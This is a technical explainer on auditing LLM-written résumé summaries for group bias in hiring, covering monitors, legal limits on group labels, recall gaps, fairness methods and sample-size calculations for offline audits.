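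Training may help, but the evidence is weak. In the Wilson experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before they screened candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants chose candidates who didn't fit a job's stereotype about 13% more often than those who took the test afterwards. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and a person's test score didn't predict their choices.

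An operator can test whether its reviewers correct or adopt the model's wording by taking 200 accurate summaries, weakening the last sentence of each without changing the facts, and mixing them into the normal queue. Reviewers see the résumé first for half of these summaries and the summary first for the other half. If they catch 80% of the weakened sentences in one half and 60% in the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator can also use the measured catch rate in the queue's cost calculation, in place of the guess about reviewers' accuracy. The operator must restore the original sentences before anyone uses the summaries to make a hiring decision.

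### Fair treatment of flagged applicants

A flag usually reflects the model's behaviour and not anything the applicant did, but the applicant may lose an interview slot if recruiters fill slots as summaries arrive and theirs waits two days for review. A monitor that uses no group labels could also delay some groups more than others. In the résumé experiment, applicants with more past jobs tended to have less stable summaries, and large swings were most common in comparisons involving Hispanic and Asian names. An offline audit by group can check whether the delays are uneven.

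Delay is fairly easy to avoid. If 200 people apply for a job and the monitor flags 5% of their summaries, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each can check all ten in 50 minutes. The operator can hold the whole shortlist until the reviewer finishes, so nobody loses a place because of a flag.

A flag can disadvantage an applicant by drawing extra scrutiny. Suppose one résumé in ten has an unexplained employment gap that recruiters notice only on a careful second reading. If only flagged applicants get a second reading, only they will lose points for the gap. Reviewers should therefore correct the wording of the model's summary and pass on no opinion of the applicant. The people who make the hiring decision shouldn't learn that a summary was flagged, because they could mistake a warning about the model for a warning about the applicant.

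Careful review can also give flagged applicants an advantage, because a person improves their summaries while other applicants keep what the model wrote. Many of those other applicants will have harmful summaries that the monitor missed. Removing names and separating facts from evaluation avoid this inequality because they apply to everyone. When reviewers keep correcting the same phrase, the operator should change the prompt for all applicants instead of correcting each summary separately.

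## Working without group labels in the live system

Leaving group labels out of the live system keeps sensitive data out of hiring decisions, but it also prevents the operator from checking whether the monitor works equally well for each group.

### Why operators leave labels out

Often the operator has no labels to use. Applicants may decline to state their race or gender, and the employer may never have asked.

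Guessing group labels from names is unreliable because many names are common in several groups. For their experiment, Nghiem and colleagues could pick first names and surnames that each indicated one racial group with a probability of about 90% or more, but an operator can't choose its applicants' names.

Wrong guesses about applicants' groups can also make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 4% of group A's summaries are harmful and 8% of group B's, the groups are equally large, and the software assigns 20% of each group to the other. The applicants it labels A have a rate of 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%, and those it labels B have 7.2%. The measured gap is 2.4 percentage points instead of 4. This calculation assumes that misclassified applicants have the same rate of harmful summaries as the rest of their group. In practice their rate may differ, because a name that gives no clue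 to race may also lead the model to write a different summary. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, cite research showing that such proxies for group membership can bias estimates.

### What the law restricts

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an operator can process them on ordinary legal grounds.

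The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to deployers, such as an employer that uses the software, and to other AI systems. One stated reason is that deployers' own actions can also cause bias. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

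The exception is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the operator must:

- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- pseudonymise the data, secure them and limit their reuse;
- restrict access to authorised people and document it;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
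- record why the processing was necessary.

The first condition matters most here. An operator can measure the effect of a name by putting invented names on test résumés, so it would struggle to justify using applicants' real ethnicity for that. It has a better argument for using real ethnicity to check whether the monitor misses more harmful summaries for one group of applicants, because real résumés contain clues that invented names don't reproduce. The condition on other parties may also prevent an operator from sending an applicant's ethnicity to a judge hosted by another company.

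The extension allows deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. A separate proposal to change EU data and privacy law was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against any individual, including by refusing to hire them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This protects members of every group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a ban on adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on any of those grounds.

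If a model's fit score counts as an employment-related test, raising it for one race or lowering that race's pass mark would violate the 1991 ban. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a flag on a summary. But an employer that corrected only one group's summaries would still treat applicants differently by group, which raises the more general problem under Title VII.

### Deciding with a label and auditing with one

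An operator is using a group label to make decisions if the label changes how it treats an individual applicant, for example by lowering the review threshold for summaries of Black applicants. It is using the label to audit if it compares results across groups afterwards and then changes the rule for everyone. Neither US provision forbids an employer from measuring its results by group.

An operator can use group labels in an audit while keeping them out of the live system. A US credit rule quoted by Lahoti and colleagues prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing whether the lender complies with fair-lending law. A hiring operator can do something similar by storing labels where neither the live system nor the reviewers can access them, and using them only in the offline audit.

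### Fewer harmful summaries and a wider gap

A monitor can greatly reduce the number of harmful summaries and still leave one group relatively worse off. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and reviewers fix every harmful summary the monitor flags.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful summaries before monitoring | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Summaries flagged | 100 | 100 | 200 |
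| Harmful summaries caught | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Harmful summaries left | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The total falls from 120 to 50, but B's burden rises from twice A's to four times A's. The cause is the flags' lower recall for B:

ratio after = ratio before × (1 − recall for B) ÷ (1 − recall for A)

Recall is 75% for A and 50% for B, so the flags miss 25% of A's harmful summaries and 50% of B's. This raises the ratio of B's harmful summaries to A's from 2 before flagging to 2 × 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 4 among those missed. The flags would have to catch 60 of B's harmful summaries to keep the ratio at 2, and 70 to leave both groups with the same number missed.

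Whether the monitor has made things fairer depends on the measure. The difference between the groups falls from 40 harmful summaries to 30, and group B has half as many as before. An operator who most wants to help the worst-off group could call this progress, while one who wants equal treatment would be concerned about the ratio between the groups.

Reviewers cannot detect the problem from the queue, because it is in the summaries that nobody reviewed. They see 100 flags from each group, and a larger share of B's flags are correct (40% compared with 30%).

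Recall could differ in this way if the groups' summaries have different faults. If the flags caught all the harmful wording that varies between runs or judges and none that stays the same, group A would have 30 unstable harmful summaries and 10 stable ones, and group B would have 40 of each.

Monitoring without labels can still put a ceiling on the harm to any group. Even if every remaining harmful summary belonged to one group,

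group's harmful rate ≤ overall harmful rate ÷ group's share of applicants

In the example, the overall rate falls from 6% to 2.5%, so the ceiling for a group with half the applicants falls from 12% to 5%. B's actual rate falls from 8% to 4%. The ceiling is much less useful for small groups. A group with 5% of the applicants still has a ceiling of 50% after monitoring. The operator can estimate the remaining overall rate from the random sample of unflagged summaries.

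### Flags that fall unevenly

Automatic filters that never receive a group label can still flag text about some groups more often than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that remove text from training data and three guardrails, which are models that block unsafe text in live systems. The audit used web sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The table shows the share of sentences that four of the seven systems each flagged.

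| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The largest gap was for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. By contrast, HateBase, a list of slurs, flagged a larger share of sentences about cisgender people (5.7%) than about transgender people (3.5%), because it contains no slurs aimed specifically at transgender people.

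These rates come only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not rates for ordinary text. The audit also did not hold the rest of the sentence constant. Web pages that mention transgender people or women may contain more sexual material, which would explain some of the difference.

Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. This suggests many false alarms, although the sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on. The paper doesn't break these figures down by group, so they don't show that flags on sentences about transgender people were wrong more often.

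This audit groups texts by the people they mention, not by who wrote them, so it is fairly relevant to résumé summaries, which also describe someone. A summary that mentions work for a transgender support group could be flagged when one about a sports club wouldn't be. Requiring several judges to agree might not help, because all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often.

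A judge that receives no group label can still match some groups' ratings better than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on a five-point scale, and compared their ratings with those of people from different groups. The models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people, and about equally close to men's and women's. Instruction-tuned models, the usual choice for a judge, matched white raters better than Black raters, by an average gap equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. If white and Black recruiters read an evaluative sentence differently, such a judge may therefore tend to flag what white recruiters would notice.

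### When one group's errors are the confident ones

A monitor that sends uncertain cases to people and lets the rest through resembles *selective classification*, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. As the models declined more cases, their average accuracy on the rest rose in every dataset, but the results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much less consistent.

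In MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst when the models answered only half of all cases. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, a set of photographs used here for identifying hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model answered fewer cases. Within that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was confident.

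To explain this, Jones and colleagues define a *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. If *F*(*x*) is the share of cases with a margin of *x* or less, the accuracy at threshold τ is

accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) ÷ (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

For a broad class of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, raising the threshold provably increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%.

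Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for group A and −0.5 for group B. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 has these effects:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 84% | 31% |
| Accuracy on cases the model still answers | 96% | 18% |
| Errors before, as a share of all cases | 16% | 69% |
| Confident errors left, as a share of all cases | 2% | 31% |

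The last two rows are more relevant to monitoring, because a person handles the cases that the model declines. If that person always gets them right, both groups have fewer errors, but the ratio of B's error rate to A's rises from about 4 to more than 13. The same could happen with summaries if judges confidently overlook most of one group's faults.

The five datasets probably show this problem at its worst. Jones and colleagues chose them because models were known to rely on misleading cues in them, such as a chest tube when diagnosing fluid around the lungs. Nobody appears to have tested how often the problem occurs when a monitor selects hiring summaries for review.

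### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

A model trained to minimise average error can perform badly on a small group because that group contributes little to the average. Some methods try to prevent this without group labels by giving more weight to the cases the model handles worst.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use *distributionally robust optimisation*. The developer assumes that every group makes up at least a share α of the data. The method then minimises the worst average loss that can result from reweighting the data within a chi-squared distance of (1/α − 1)². This limit is large enough to allow putting all the weight on any one group, so no group's average loss can exceed that worst average, even though nobody knows who belongs to which group.

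In practice, training leaves out every case whose loss is below a level η and minimises the average of (loss − η)² for the rest. With η at 0.5, losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16, so the highest loss counts four times as much as the middle one.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. People used the system to copy tweets from one of the two sets, then rated it. In simulations based on those ratings, median satisfaction for the African-American English group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the Standard American English group.

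The main objection is that a badly handled case may be an outlier or have a wrong label, rather than belong to a neglected group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can look like a minority group. They also call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the cases it protects may not match the groups that have historically faced discrimination. Hiring is surely another such decision.

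Lahoti and colleagues try to avoid outliers by training two models against each other. One makes predictions, and the other gives more weight to cases in regions of the data where the first makes many errors. They keep the second model simple so that it can find a pattern such as "low income and a positive label" but can't easily single out one odd case.

The next table shows AUC for the worst-off group on three datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column shows results for a method that uses group labels during training to give smaller groups more weight.

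| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues | Lahoti and colleagues | Weighting by group label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.679 |

The two-model method did about a point better than ordinary training on the Adult and LSAC datasets, but worse on COMPAS. The gains depend on whether the other data about a person contain clues to their group. A simple model could predict race from those data with 90% accuracy for Adult and 94% for LSAC, but only 61% for COMPAS. COMPAS is also known to have unreliable outcome labels. When Lahoti and colleagues corrupted outcome labels in the Adult data, both methods that don't use group labels got worse, and the older one deteriorated sharply once more than 20% of the outcome labels were wrong.

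An operator usually can't retrain a commercial model that writes summaries, but it could use these methods to train its own classifier to flag harmful ones. Label noise would be a serious problem. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random summaries, 20 of which are harmful, and misjudge 5% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. They will correctly mark 19 as harmful and wrongly mark 49 more. A method that focuses on the hardest cases could focus largely on those 49 mistakes. If a second reviewer checked all 68 and made mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, about 18 correct labels and two or three wrong ones would remain.

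### The case for using labels live

The best argument for using group labels in live decisions, where the law allows it, is that the operator can correct unequal recall directly. In the earlier example, the operator could lower the threshold for group B until the system flagged 70 of its 80 harmful summaries, leaving 10 unflagged in each group. A single threshold for both groups might not achieve this. With live labels, the operator would also notice a new problem within days, while an occasional audit might take months to find it.

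But to set such a threshold, the operator must first know the recall for each group, which requires an audit in which people review unflagged summaries and compare them by group. The estimates would also be poor, because in the example a random sample of 300 unflagged summaries from each group would contain only about 13 harmful ones for B and 3 for A. A lower threshold would also cause more false alarms for B, with any delay or extra scrutiny they bring. It wouldn't help applicants who hadn't stated their group.

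Speed is a stronger argument for using labels, but they aren't needed in the decision itself. A separate team could calculate group totals every week without giving the live system or the reviewers access to anyone's label.

Giving the judges group labels could make their ratings worse. When Occhipinti and colleagues told models to rate a text as a member of a particular group would, the ratings tended to move towards those of real members for majority groups and away from them for minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness. The labels in that experiment described the rater, not the person in the text, but the result is a reason to doubt that a judge would use an applicant's label sensibly.

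A compromise is to use group labels in training and leave them out of live decisions. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error of the worst-performing group, which made accuracy much more equal across groups from the start. When those models declined uncertain cases, accuracy improved for the worst-performing groups as well. An operator would still need lawful access to group labels for the training data.

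The live system can also test whether names affect a summary without knowing the applicant's group. It can generate the summary under invented names associated with several groups and flag the summary if the wording varies more between names than between repeated runs with the same name. This takes several extra generations per applicant and, unlike removing the name, detects the effect without preventing it. It also can't detect a slant that stays the same under every name.

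For that kind of slant, the operator can add a signal that applies to every applicant, such as a judge that compares each summary with the résumé. If the new signal caught half of the stable harmful summaries left in the example, group A would have 5 remaining and group B would have 20. The ratio would still be four to one, but 20 of the 25 applicants who benefited would be in group B.

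## Checking offline, by group, whether the tail has improved

Only an offline group audit can show whether a monitor without group labels has left one group with most of the remaining harmful summaries. The auditor can do most of this work on test résumés with invented names, which avoids the legal limits on using applicants' real ethnicity. The auditor first has to decide what counts as improvement, because the tail can shrink on one measure and stay the same on another.

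### What to measure

An audit can ask four questions about the tail:

- How often does a name swap cause a large change in the score? The across/within ratio compares this rate with the rate for repetition.
- Do some groups' names take part in large changes more often than others? This is a group's *tail exposure*.
- Do the large changes favour one group?
- Does the monitor miss a larger share of one group's harmful summaries?

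Nghiem and colleagues answer the second and third questions for each of their eight groups. The table shows Gemma's agency results. Exposure is the rate at which swapping the group's name for another group's moved the score by more than τ, divided by the rate for repetition. The last column is calculated from the paper's measure of direction.

| Names | Tail exposure | Large changes that favoured the group |
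|---|---|---|
| Hispanic women | 1.77 | 50.8% |
| White women | 1.73 | 51.1% |
| Hispanic men | 1.72 | 49.9% |
| Black women | 1.68 | 51.4% |
| Asian women | 1.66 | 49.7% |
| Asian men | 1.66 | 48.8% |
| White men | 1.62 | 48.4% |
| Black men | 1.60 | 50.0% |

Gemma does badly on sensitivity, since large changes were 60% to 77% more common after a name swap than after repetition. But the changes split almost evenly in direction for every group, so an auditor who tested only direction would approve the model.

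The differences in exposure are modest. Repetition causes a large change in about 5% of cases, so the rates are about 8.9% for Hispanic women's names and 8.0% for Black men's. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates. Still, Hispanic women's names were among the three most exposed in all four models, and Black men's were the least exposed or tied for least, so the pattern is probably not pure chance.

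A model can also do well on sensitivity and badly on direction. In the yes-or-no hiring test by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers to the two names in 5.8% of pairs, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to only the white name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443. McNemar's test checks for this kind of imbalance using only the pairs with different answers. If *b* of them favour one group and *c* the other, the statistic is

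χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The value is 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the older model clearly favours white names, even though it changes its answer less often.

None of the first three questions would reliably reveal a small, steady slant. If every woman's summary scored 0.03 lower for agency, that shift alone would not exceed Gemma's threshold of 0.169, so the audit should still compare group averages.

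Whether a test finds a direction also depends on the sample size. Nghiem and colleagues found that no race-gender group scored highest unusually often across 446 matched sets. By chance, each group would score highest in 12.5% of sets. A test of that size had an 80% chance of detecting a single favoured group only if that group scored highest in about 18% of sets, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

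The fourth question takes the most work to answer because people have to find the harmful summaries. With 100 harmful summaries per group, the estimate of recall has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If 2% of summaries are harmful, finding that many means reading about 5,000 per group. Planting the same weakened sentence under every name can't replace this reading, because a flag based only on the text will treat all the copies alike and show no difference in recall.

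### Whether instability that favours no group is unfair

Nghiem and colleagues cite two works to argue that Gemma's instability is unfair. The first is Kusner and colleagues' paper on counterfactual fairness, which gives an exact condition. Suppose a person has characteristics *x* and belongs to group *a*. A decision Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible outcome *y* and every other group *a′*,

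P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

where Ŷ(a′) is the decision the same person would have received as a member of group *a′*.

This condition compares probabilities, not single outputs. A model that gave every applicant a poor summary 10% of the time, whatever their name, would satisfy it, so a score that changes with the name does not by itself show a violation. GPT-4o-mini comes close to meeting the condition, while Gemma appears to violate it.

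The standard also covers more than a name swap. Anything the person's group influenced may also change in the counterfactual, such as the clubs they joined or the school they attended. A model that ignores names could still fail by reacting to those clues.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter alternative called *counterfactual invariance*, which limits the average difference between two outputs whose prompts differ only in the protected characteristic. GPT-4o-mini looks worse than Gemma by this standard because its agency score changes more after a name swap. Xu and colleagues criticise the measure because it doesn't allow for ordinary variation between runs, which accounts for nearly all of the change in GPT-4o-mini's score.

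The second work gives Nghiem and colleagues less support than they suggest. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not a moral concern unless some other right is involved. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they use it for decisions that don't serve the decision-maker's own aims. On this view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the people it turns away. An applicant who loses one interview because of a chance phrase would have no complaint on these grounds.

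Creel and Hellman are concerned about scale. When many employers use the same system, it can shut the same person out of a large part of the job market, even if the system passes the usual group tests. They cite a report that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screener. They recommend making decisions less uniform, partly by adding randomness.

Suppose a person applies to ten employers, and each new summary has a 10% chance of containing a diminishing phrase. If every employer generates its own summary independently, the chance that all ten summaries contain such a phrase is one in ten billion. If a recruitment platform sends one stored summary to all ten, the chance is 10%. Making the model's output perfectly repeatable would improve its results on repetition tests but could make it more likely that an applicant gets a poor summary at every employer. An audit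 should therefore also check whether the same applicants get poor summaries across postings, runs and employers.

When there is a pass mark, score changes can do more harm than good even if increases and decreases are equally common. Suppose most applicants in two groups would score 7 and need 6 to pass. An unusual summary changes the score by two points for 89 out of 1,000 applicants in one group and 80 out of 1,000 in the other. If half of these changes raise the score and half lower it, about 44 applicants fail as a result in the first group and 40 in the second. Nobody gains from the increases, because these applicants would have passed anyway. Higher tail exposure is therefore a disadvantage in itself for well-qualified applicants.

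### Building and running the test

The basic method, called a *correspondence experiment*, comes from studies of human employers. Researchers send fictitious applications that differ only in the name and count the replies. In the best-known example, described by Gao and colleagues, applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names in Boston and Chicago. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposed using this method to audit language models and found moderate differences by race and gender.

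According to a summary of that research by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, the eleven models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men. The researchers also tried the adverse impact ratio, a common audit measure that compares groups' selection rates, but its results were too imprecise for strong conclusions.

To check whether a change to the monitor has helped, an auditor can extend the method to the whole pipeline:

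1. Write down the measures, thresholds and main comparisons before generating anything.
2. Select several hundred résumés and pair them with real postings.
3. Put each résumé under at least two names from every group.
4. Run every version through the old pipeline and the new one, including the flags, repairs and human review.
5. Store each output under a random number. In a separate table, record which name and group each number belongs to.
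6. Score all the outputs without access to that table. Fix the scores, then join the two tables.

The postings in step 2 should vary in style, because results from a few similar postings may not apply to others. Most hiring audits treat the posting as fixed, but *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording and found that it can itself trigger bias.

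Using two names per group in step 3 allows a swap between two names from the same group, a control the original experiment lacked.

The test résumés should suggest a group through names or similar clues rather than state it. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, gave models sentences that differed only in an adjective such as "White" or "Asian". The models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about white people as negative unusually often. The probable cause is that people often write "Black president" but seldom "White president", so the second phrase is unusual input for a model. An audit that used such labels might measure how a model responds to unusual English.

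Steps 5 and 6 keep the labels apart because a reviewer who knows the group may rate the text differently, and an analyst who sees early results by group may choose the threshold that shows the most improvement.

The auditor should also check that failed outputs are equally common in every group, because removing more from one group than another could create or hide a difference. In the résumé experiment, the first filter removed between 4.03% and 4.10% of each group's summaries, so it could hardly have affected the comparison.

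### Analysing matched groups

Eight versions of a summary form 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one unusual summary appears in seven of them. Nghiem and colleagues therefore calculated one result per matched group, such as the range of its fit scores, and ran their tests on those results. Matched groups can overlap too. The 57,808 groups in their main analysis came from only 1,073 résumés, so a few odd résumés could affect many groups.

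One remedy is to resample whole clusters. Gao and colleagues had four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random with replacement, kept all four pairs for each, and calculated the gap between the groups. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. A résumé audit can resample résumés in the same way.

Testing all 28 pairs of groups at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false positives on average if no real differences existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each *p*-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 28, or 0.0018. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their fourteen models, the racial gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant.

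Nghiem and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p₍k₎ ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

and counts that result and all those before it as significant. If the three smallest of 28 *p*-values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, their limits are 0.0018, 0.0036 and 0.0054, so all three pass. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni. The method suits a search for groups that need attention, while Bonferroni is safer for a public claim about one group.

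### How many pairs the audit needs

For Gemma's most affected pair of groups, 9.6% of name swaps caused a large change. Suppose the operator hopes a new repair will reduce this to 7.0%. Since repetition alone causes about 5%, the repair would remove more than half of the excess over that level.

If the old and new pipelines process different résumés, the number of pairs of summaries needed for each pipeline is

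n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The answer is about 1,760 pairs for each pipeline. A Bonferroni correction for 28 comparisons replaces 1.96 with 3.12 and raises the number to about 3,500.

The auditor can do better by running the same résumés through both pipelines. Only cases that enter or leave the tail then carry information. If a share *b* leaves and a share *c* enters, let δ = b − c and ψ = b + c. The number of pairs is

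n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² ÷ δ²

The improvement is 2.6 percentage points in every row of the next table.

| Leave the tail | Enter the tail | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 1.0% | 530 |
| 5.6% | 3.0% | 1,000 |
| 8.9% | 6.3% | 1,770 |

The last row assumes that landing in the tail under the old pipeline is independent of landing there under the new one. Pairing then halves the number of résumés needed but not the number of summaries, because each résumé has to go through both pipelines. The first row is more likely to apply when the new pipeline starts from the same saved summaries and repairs only the flagged ones, since most of the text stays identical.

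All these figures assume independent pairs. If each résumé supplies 15 pairs and results from the same résumé have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.1, or 2.4. That raises 1,760 pairs to about 4,200, which would take roughly 280 résumés.

Detection quickly becomes impractical as effects get smaller. Without names, GPT-4o-mini might show a fall from about 5.3% to 5.0%, and detecting it would take about 85,000 pairs for each pipeline. An audit of a few thousand pairs would probably find no difference, whether or not the change worked.

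Comparing improvements between groups is also harder than measuring the improvement in one group. Suppose large changes fall from 9% to 6% for one group and from 9% to 8% for another. Even if only the first drop is statistically significant, that doesn't prove the first group benefited more. The auditor has to test the difference between the two improvements, and detecting a difference of a given size takes twice as many pairs in each group as detecting an improvement of that size.

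### Improvements that are not real

Flagged summaries tend to look better when the model generates them again, even without any repair, because of *regression to the mean*. Suppose 100 summaries were flagged for a phrase that the model uses on only 10% of runs. Running the model again will remove the phrase from about 90 of them. An operator who rewrites all 100 and finds 92 improved might credit the rewriting with 92 successes when it added about two.

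The auditor can solve this problem by randomly assigning half of the flagged test cases to the repair and half to plain regeneration, then judging both halves in the same way. Detecting a difference between 90% and 95% success takes about 430 cases in each half. If the monitor flags 5% of summaries, the auditor needs about 17,000 summaries to get enough flagged cases. The auditor should also have some flagged cases scored again unchanged, to measure how much the judges' scores vary for the same text.

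Measuring the tail across all summaries, flagged or not, avoids the selection that causes regression to the mean. But it can't show whether the repair helped or regeneration alone would have been enough, so it's also useful to compare the two directly.

Recalculating the threshold can also hide an improvement. Suppose a change halves every movement in Gemma's agency scores, whether it comes from repetition or from a name swap. The threshold, which is the 95th percentile for repetition, falls from 0.169 to 0.085. With the new threshold, 9.6% of swaps still count as large and the across/within ratio is still 1.93, even though fewer than 5% of swaps would count as large under the old threshold.

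The error can also go the other way. If a new prompt makes the model less consistent, the recalculated threshold rises and the ratio can fall towards 1, even though applicants' summaries now vary more. The auditor should first report the rates for swaps and repetition at the old threshold, to check whether applicants face fewer large changes, and then report the ratio at a new threshold, to measure how much variation the name still adds beyond repetition.

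Islam's experiment showed why neither the judge that chose the repairs nor the score that raised the flags should grade the result.

### Other ways to audit

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 could replace or supplement the matched-group audit, but each measures something slightly different.

Xu and colleagues developed FiSCo for long answers. To compare two answers, a model splits each into separate claims and checks whether the other answer supports them. The similarity is the share of all the claims that have support. If one answer makes five claims, the other makes four, and six of the nine have support, the similarity is 0.67. FiSCo then tests whether answers for different groups are less similar on average than answers for the same group. Because each group contains several names, the same-group comparison includes the variation between names.

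FiSCo would suit the three factual sentences of a summary, where one version might omit an achievement. It suits the evaluative sentence less well, because it could treat "able to direct staff" and "staff management" as supporting each other. It also compares averages, which can hide a few extreme cases.

Its significance test probably gives p-values that are too small. Ten answers in each of two groups give 100 comparisons between groups and 90 within them. The test treats all 190 as independent, although they come from only 20 answers. Shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the result each time would be a fairer test.

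*Active auditing* is designed to estimate the gap between groups with fewer queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models that both reproduce the scores seen so far. One makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The next queries go to the texts on which the two models disagree most. For a deliberately biased toxicity classifier, the method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini matching biographies to professions, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the advantage in the second test shrank to 148 queries against 212.

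That gap is a difference in ranking accuracy (AUC) between the groups. An auditor needs correct answers and group labels to calculate it, and a few extreme cases barely affect it. The queries are also deliberately unrepresentative, so the auditor can't reuse them as a random sample to estimate a tail rate. The method would help more with checking a hiring score than with finding rare wording.

A third design uses new material in every round, so that models can't have seen the test in training. In *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), models explained current news stories to readers who described themselves with one of 42 identities. Each identity was paired with seven types of question, giving 294 prompts per story. The researchers measured how much the answers differed between identities and, when repeated answers were available, subtracted the variation within each identity.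 They set negative results to zero, which makes the average slightly positive even when identity has no effect, because only the positive chance differences remain.

Haque and colleagues say that a high score calls for human review and does not prove harm. This caution is needed because a tax story can affect a student and a pensioner differently, so the answers should differ. In a matched résumé test, the qualifications are the same, so that reason for different answers does not apply. An offline check could easily copy the use of fresh job postings.

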